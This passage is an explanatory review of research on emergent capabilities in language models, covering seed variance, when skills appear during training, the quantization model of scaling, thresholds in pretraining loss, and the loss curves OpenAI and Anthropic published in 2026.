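| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

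The average rises by 17 percentage points at every step. But a chart with one run per size has a 57% chance of showing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and the jump can come at any size. Using the same seed at every size doesn't prevent this, because networks of different sizes still get unrelated starting values.

### Two groups of runs at one size

Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues report this pattern in real networks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs at each network size. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% mostly rose gradually. By picking particular seeds, the researchers could draw either a sudden jump or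 a fairly straight line from the same experiment.

There was also a real threshold. Very successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead of depth. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a chart of single runs would probably put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced exact-match scoring with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no pass/fail threshold. The runs still fell into two groups, so exact-match scoring can't be the only cause of the split.

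In a second task, the networks had to count from one number to another over longer stretches than in training. Average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Some of the dips seen in larger models could have the same cause.

Models in the low group have sometimes learned the wrong rule rather than nothing. In a grammar task, networks had to turn statements into questions, and their training examples fitted two rules. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the wrong rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In one setup, three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences like this. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but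 some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored near 0% and didn't produce answers in the required form, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored in the higher range. This is weaker evidence about how knowledge or reasoning emerges, because the groups differed mainly in whether they followed the answer format, and most of the network started with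 the same values in every run.

### When a skill appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when a model acquires a skill in each training run. They used ten runs each of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Most of these runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which varied both the starting parameters and the composition of the training batches between runs. The differences between runs therefore can't be attributed to the starting parameters alone, although Baherwani and colleagues describe them that way.

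In the main test, the model reads a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to predict the missing token. Baherwani and colleagues counted the skill as learned if the right token was the model's most probable choice at the end of training. They then looked for the first saved snapshot where this was true.

All ten runs learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The results were similar for three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence like the one about Mary, John and the drink.

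Even the probability of the right token changed abruptly, staying very low and then rising sharply between two neighbouring snapshots. Exact matching of long answers can't explain this because the answer is one token, and a pass mark can't explain it because probability is a continuous measure. However, most snapshots are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, so the rise could have been gradual within that interval, which is under 1% of the training run.

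Model size affects how many runs learn the skill and how early they learn it. If every run stops after the same amount of training, a skill that larger models tend to learn earlier will be missing from most small models and present in most large ones. A chart with one run per model size could then show a threshold, even though some small models learned the skill and others might have learned it with more training.

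Some results vary less. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at 410 million parameters. But runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, so runs with similar averages can get different questions right. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that nine 160-million-parameter Pythia runs, each varying the seed, the data order or the starting parameters, all went through a period of below-chance accuracy on a task with a repeated name.

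### Borrowing attention patterns from a later snapshot

To find out what had changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared snapshots from just before and just after a skill appeared. They used a form of activation patching, running the earlier model on the test prompt with one head's attention weights replaced by the later model's. They left the head's values and the feed-forward layers unchanged.

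They did this for each head separately and picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right token. Replacing the weights of all 16 together recovered most of the later model's performance, but replacing those of any single head did not. In the repetition task, the 16 included both parts of an induction circuit. In the task with names, a head that had attended strongly to "John" switched most of its attention to "Mary".

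In terms of associative memory, the earlier model could already use the right values but couldn't yet match its query to the right keys. This fits *Birth of a Transformer*, which describes the matrix that turns a retrieved value into an output as forming before the keys do.

However, these tasks mostly consist of finding the right word and copying it, so giving a model the right attention weights gives it most of the solution. A skill that also requires calculation might not appear so easily. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test. Different prompts for the same task gave partly different heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, two repetition prompts shared about 6 of their 16 heads on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The skill could also appear at different times for different prompts, so acquiring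 a skill is less of a single event than the charts suggest.

### Why some patterns are hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks that have one. In the first task, a model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each new bit indicates whether the number of 1s among three particular earlier bits is odd or even, and the model has to learn which three. Identifying only two of them doesn't help, because the third can always reverse the answer. A partly correct attention pattern therefore does little to improve the model's predictions, which helps explain the long plateaus.

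The loss fell in steps, each corresponding to one output bit. At one drop the researchers examined, two heads narrowed their attention to the right positions at the same time. When the researchers added a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the difficult part had been finding those positions.

The difficulty depended on the length of the input and the number of relevant bits. With 8 input bits, models learned every version of the task. With 16, they struggled most when each answer depended on about half the bits. With 32, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on one bit or all of them.

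The second task used rows of coloured cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The model had to work out from the rows so far which of 256 rules applied. It always had to find the same small window, but longer rows made the initial plateau much longer. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the model was given help finding the window, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly had no effect on the plateau.

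Adding attention heads lowered the loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for patterns separately, so extra heads improve the odds that one finds the right pattern. This could explain why larger models acquire skills earlier and more reliably. But heads can be too small. When the total width of 128 numbers was split into 128 heads of one number each, the model learned the bit task quickly but was much slower on the coloured cells, probably because its heads couldn't hold enough information about the rule. Adding layers, which also makes a model larger, helped with the cells but made the bit task harder.

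The attention patterns in both artificial tasks depend only on position, whereas an induction head has to match content. The Pythia models all had well under a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more complex skills in the same way.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss

If models acquire skills in jumps, why does the pretraining loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this by treating a model's knowledge as a collection of separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as continuing a list of numbers. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The share of text that needs skill number k is

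p_k = c / k^(α + 1),

where α is positive and c makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that α is 1, and that a missing skill adds exactly 1 to the loss on every token that needs it. Then c is about 0.61, and the average loss falls as follows:

| Skills learned | Tokens covered | Extra loss from missing skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.058 |
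| 20 | 97% | 0.030 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.006 |

Once the model has learned a few skills, doubling their number roughly halves the extra loss. The curve looks smooth because each new skill affects little of the text. Learning the tenth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.006, but on a test of that skill alone the extra loss drops from 1 to 0.

The extra loss after a model learns n skills is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the extra loss follows the same power law in model size. For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083, so a tenfold increase in parameters would cut the extra loss by only about 17%.

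They tested the idea on 500 versions of the odd-or-even problem, some much more common in the training data than others. The total loss followed a power law, while each version went from unsolved to solved at a particular scale, roughly from most to least common. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured the same effect during training with 64 such problems. The drop in the overall loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on a single problem.

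The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens through Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several. This could mean that most tokens need several skills, or that there are no discrete skills at all. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete. They also had only one run per size, and they warn that even the sharp drops could be noise.

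Evidence from training is somewhat stronger. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) divides the loss into parts and finds many abrupt improvements that the average hides. But according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the simple model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps, though it predicts well how loss falls with model size. It also treats skills as independent, although reasoning often depends on combining other skills.

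### The order of skills

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that models learn skills in a shared order, with simple skills before the combinations that need them. They tested snapshots of ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 short tasks. Of these, 38 were combinations, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals.

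For each model, they ranked the tasks by the first snapshot in which the model scored over 80%. The average rank correlation over all 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions early, followed by changing letter case, then word forms, then translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic and most combined tasks later.

In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in 3 before both. Those 3 all involved picking out a first letter.

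This regularity is impressive for models with different training data, but some of it may come from the scoring. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 64% of the time, so the combined task would reach the 80% threshold later even if joining the steps took no extra skill. The scoring also treated tasks a model never learned as tied for last, which could raise the correlation if most models failed the same hard tasks. When Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5.

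Skills can appear in the same order across training runs even if their timing varies randomly. The snapshots were about 20 billion tokens apart and covered up to a trillion tokens, so a skill could appear several billion tokens early or late without changing its place in the ranking. The order also depends on the training data. In Minniti and colleagues' artificial tasks, networks learned simple problems before the problems that combined them when both were about equally common. When the combined problems were five times as common, the networks learned most of them before the simple ones.

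Liu and colleagues could also estimate accuracy on a combined task throughout training without testing that task. They used the other tasks' scores and gave more weight to tasks that the model represented similarly. Across models, these estimates accounted for about 68–84% of the variation. Because the method needs the other tasks' scores from the same moment in training, it can fill in a missing accuracy curve but can't forecast later accuracy.

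### Forecasting a single run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) claims that one can predict when a particular training run will learn to copy with an induction circuit. The circuit needs a head that attends to the previous token, and that head is the early sign.

An earlier method, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), uses the batch size and the length of the training texts to predict when induction heads form. Doubling the batch size reduces the predicted number of training steps by about 28%, and doubling the text length reduces it by about 34%. But the method predicts the same number of steps for every seed.

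Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. The order in which the runs crossed it almost matched the order in which they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). The overall loss ranked the runs equally well, but only about 50 steps before they learned to copy.

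Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which copying would appear, and it was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms on models that couldn't learn copying, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer.

The rule failed in a language where the previous token was useful for other reasons. There, all ten models that couldn't learn to copy still developed the warning sign. Requiring early signs of copying at the same time removed these false alarms. The 975-step gap also depended on the learning rate (the size of each training update), and halving the rate made the gap 2.27 times as long. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that copying appears at about 1.19 times the step at which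 the warning sign appears. In five new runs at another learning rate, the ratio fell within the predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36.

Howe's work is careful and reports failures as well as successes, but it improves only modestly on a simple guess. Always predicting step 6,525 for the original 30 runs would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The more general rule is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, its range is about 1,400 steps wide, while the fastest and slowest of the original runs were only 1,750 steps apart.

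A bigger obstacle is that the method needs a known precursor. The previous-token head is half of the induction circuit, so Howe is detecting a mechanism that is already partly built. For most skills, including multi-step reasoning, nobody knows which precursor to look for. Howe found that the same precursor appeared before copying did in the public Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 models, but couldn't use their snapshots to test forecasts for individual seeds. Developers of the largest models usually have only one training run and no matching models that can't learn the skill, so they couldn't easily measure how often the method gives false alarms.

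Skills can also fade after they appear. Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models can switch back and forth between behaviours during pretraining, and that this switching shows up even when researchers measure probabilities instead of scoring answers as right or wrong.

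Howe's experiments also don't test whether a run will learn a skill at all. All 30 ordinary runs eventually learned to copy, and the only runs that failed were those in which Howe had made the skill impossible to learn. In the smaller Pythia models, some runs learned the repetition task and others of the same size never did, though no one had done anything to prevent it.

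## From training loss to ability: thresholds and forecasts

Howe's method works only for skills with a known precursor. A forecast based on pretraining loss would not need one, and developers can estimate that loss before they train a model. If abilities appeared at fixed levels of loss, developers could use the estimate to predict what the model would be able to do.

### Models compared at the same loss

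Model size is a poor guide to ability because training varies so much. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, despite using less training compute, because it was trained on more text and its developers had filtered that text better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, therefore compares models at equal loss instead of equal size.

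The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and basic design for each. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a snapshot of each model and tested it on 12 tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, all three models followed the same curve on each task. A large model early in training did about as well as a small model with the same loss much later in training. When they plotted scores against training compute instead, the models followed separate curves on most tasks.

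On eight of the tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The answer format can't explain the difference, because one of the reading tests that improved from the start also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks are harder.

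Each of the three model sizes had only one training run, and a single run can show a misleading jump. But the jumps in all three models would probably not have occurred at the same loss by chance.

The threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score summed over all four options (lower is better). The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without getting better at identifying the right answer. A model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 therefore count as progress, and those began at the threshold.

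Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Since both a larger model and a longer training run can lower the loss, this definition covers emergence with scale and emergence during training, two meanings that are easy to confuse. Like the 2022 definition, it requires no particular change inside the network.

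The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. Suppose one tokenizer splits a word into two tokens, and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 per token. With a tokenizer that keeps the word whole, a model that predicts the word equally well gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. The text matters too, because a model with a loss of 1 on code and 3 on prose can have the same average loss as a model with a loss of 2 on both.

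The researchers also found the threshold only by training models past it. They warn that extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss can't predict every ability, and they say further thresholds may or may not exist.

### From lower loss to combined skills

Why should a slightly lower loss bring any new ability? Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, begin with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to models like Chinchilla:

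loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language itself, since no model can know which of several suitable words a writer will choose. The rest is excess loss, which a better model could avoid. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.10, including 0.49 of excess. With ten times as many of both, the loss is 1.86 and the excess 0.25. The total has fallen by only 12%, but the avoidable part has halved.

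A sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd illustrates how misunderstanding leads to excess loss: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" refers to the councilmen. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each group has a loss of 0.69 on the question of who feared violence, and all of that loss is excess. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on comprehension questions like this closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.

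They also assume that understanding any short text takes k skills, drawn at random from a long list. They define a model's competence at a skill as the share of texts requiring that skill for which the model answers the questions correctly.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. It might fail at some skills much more than 10% of the time, because its mistakes could be concentrated in the texts that need those skills. But each of those texts also needs other skills, chosen at random, so the mistakes can't all fall on a few skills. A theorem about random graphs gives a limit that holds whichever texts the model gets wrong. If each text needs 4 skills, at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of no more than about 40%. The limit falls to 31% with 8 skills per text and to 24% with 16. By this reasoning, a model learns more from complex texts than from simple ones at the same loss.

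Arora and Goyal get from single skills to combinations by joining the texts in pairs. Each double text needs 2k skills, which make k pairs. If the excess loss halves, about 5% of single texts contain mistakes, so at most 10% of double texts do. The theorem then gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills that it gave for single skills before the loss halved. Another halving extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight. By the formula, each halving takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

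The model can't have memorised all these combinations. In an example from the paper, there are 10,000 skills, and a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. Three halvings later, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most sets of eight. There are 10³² ways to choose eight skills in order, so its training text could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

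This is a useful answer to the claim that language models can only repeat combinations they have seen. However, the argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The scaling formula already includes the surprising part, that loss keeps falling on text the model has never read. If predicting that text requires new combinations of skills, a model that predicts it well must be able to handle them. The theory doesn't explain how the network does this.

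The assumption that texts mix skills at random is also important. The failure of small transformers to combine isolated facts shows what can happen when related facts or skills never appear together. This failure is consistent with the theory, which only guarantees competence on texts like those in training. The theory also predicts gradual improvement, with competence at combinations following competence at single skills, so it gives no reason to expect a sudden jump at a loss of 2.2.

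Arora and Goyal also ran an informal test, asking a chatbot for a couple of lines that illustrated four skills: working out what a pronoun refers to, simple logic, simple physics and understanding sentiment. It wrote about a man named John watching a sunset and explained how the lines illustrated each skill. Chatbots did worse when the list included harder or rarer skills.

Later in 2023, Dingli Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, developed this into a test called Skill-Mix. The examiner picks several skills at random and asks for a short text that uses all of them. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, so a model is unlikely to have seen examples of most combinations. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that it combined skills in ways it had not seen in training. But the scoring depends on judgement. In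 the earlier example, the chatbot counted the mention of a sunset as simple physics. A model can also choose an easy way to use each skill when it writes a short text, but not when it does a long calculation.

### Forecasting a threshold before reaching it

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to locate thresholds using only models that had not reached them. They took snapshots of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and finetuned them (trained them further on examples of one task). The finetuned models also had a threshold, but at a higher loss, so weaker models could pass it. Finetuning on more examples raised that loss further.

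They described the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0),

where B is the score at chance, A is the slope and E is the loss at the threshold. After finetuning on D examples, the threshold is at

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are numbers that they fitted to the results. They could then reduce D in the formula to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should start to succeed without finetuning.

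They tested this on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks where stronger models had already passed the threshold. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold on all four, and often much closer. In some cases, they could make the prediction using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

An error of 0.1 in the loss can be large in practice, because by the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.10 to 2.00 takes about twice as many parameters and tokens, or more than four times the compute. Finetuning may work as a forecast because a model that still scores at chance can already have much of what a task needs. Baherwani and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models the attention patterns of a later snapshot. But forecasting by finetuning requires someone to name the skill and collect examples of it, so it can't reveal a skill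 nobody has thought to test.

Task scores often don't follow a simple curve even after they rise above chance. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data on how they change as pretraining loss falls. The researchers found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

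Until late 2026, outsiders could study these questions only in fairly small or open models. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. He therefore sees log-perplexity (another name for the loss) as the natural way to follow progress.

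According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

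METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the values. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The bend may have a more ordinary explanation than research becoming seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. gw offers this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, not as an established fact. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same values plotted against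 training compute, which could help show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits the set of test code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. Newer models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text.

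The flat part of the curve is just as important for the debate about emergence. The loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but OpenAI's models improved enormously. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of this progress came from post-training and from the move to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

### What the loss leaves out

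Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own curve, starting with Claude 1 and also falling over time. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data.

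Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Its main weakness is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these examples, with scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
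| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, but it scores well below o1 and o3, which are reasoning models. Anthropic's models show a smaller difference of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These examples are consistent with the finding that models with equal loss perform equally well, because Du and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining and kept the data and design the same. Once developers add different amounts of reinforcement learning, models with equal pretraining loss can differ in ability, whether the extra training teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable.

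Developers can also change the loss without changing what a model can do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Both problems matter for policy because Pachocki wants AI companies to base shared limits partly on loss. Kaplan objects that such limits would push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning.

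Ivanov also estimated how much capability rises when the loss stays the same. The data covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights and 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured capability by each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and fitted a formula that predicts this score from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date of the finished model.

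At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (13.3 points a year), with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web text or miscellaneous text instead of code. This partly reduces the worry about OpenAI's choice of code, though only for open models.

The release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including improvements to the pretrained models that the loss doesn't capture, so the 52% shouldn't be read as the share of progress that comes from reinforcement learning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

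### Overall capability and particular skills

Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the overall scores of Ivanov's 19 models. This is a good fit for two variables, and it suggests that people can track general capability fairly well from loss if they also allow for progress outside pretraining. An index of many benchmarks, like pretraining loss, smooths out sudden gains on single skills.

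Even general trends depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of work.

That smoothing makes a single skill much harder to forecast from the loss. If learning a skill lowers the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000, the average loss would fall by 0.0001, a twentieth of the difference in average loss between o1 and o3.

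The evidence that the mathematical results at about 0.76 mark another threshold is much weaker than the evidence for the threshold at 2.2. OpenAI's models differ in their design, data and later training, so something other than the loss may explain the results. Nobody forecast that level either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

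Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would take about five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the rate METR measured after February 2026, but almost three years at the earlier rate. Neither rate helps predict which skills a model would have at that loss.
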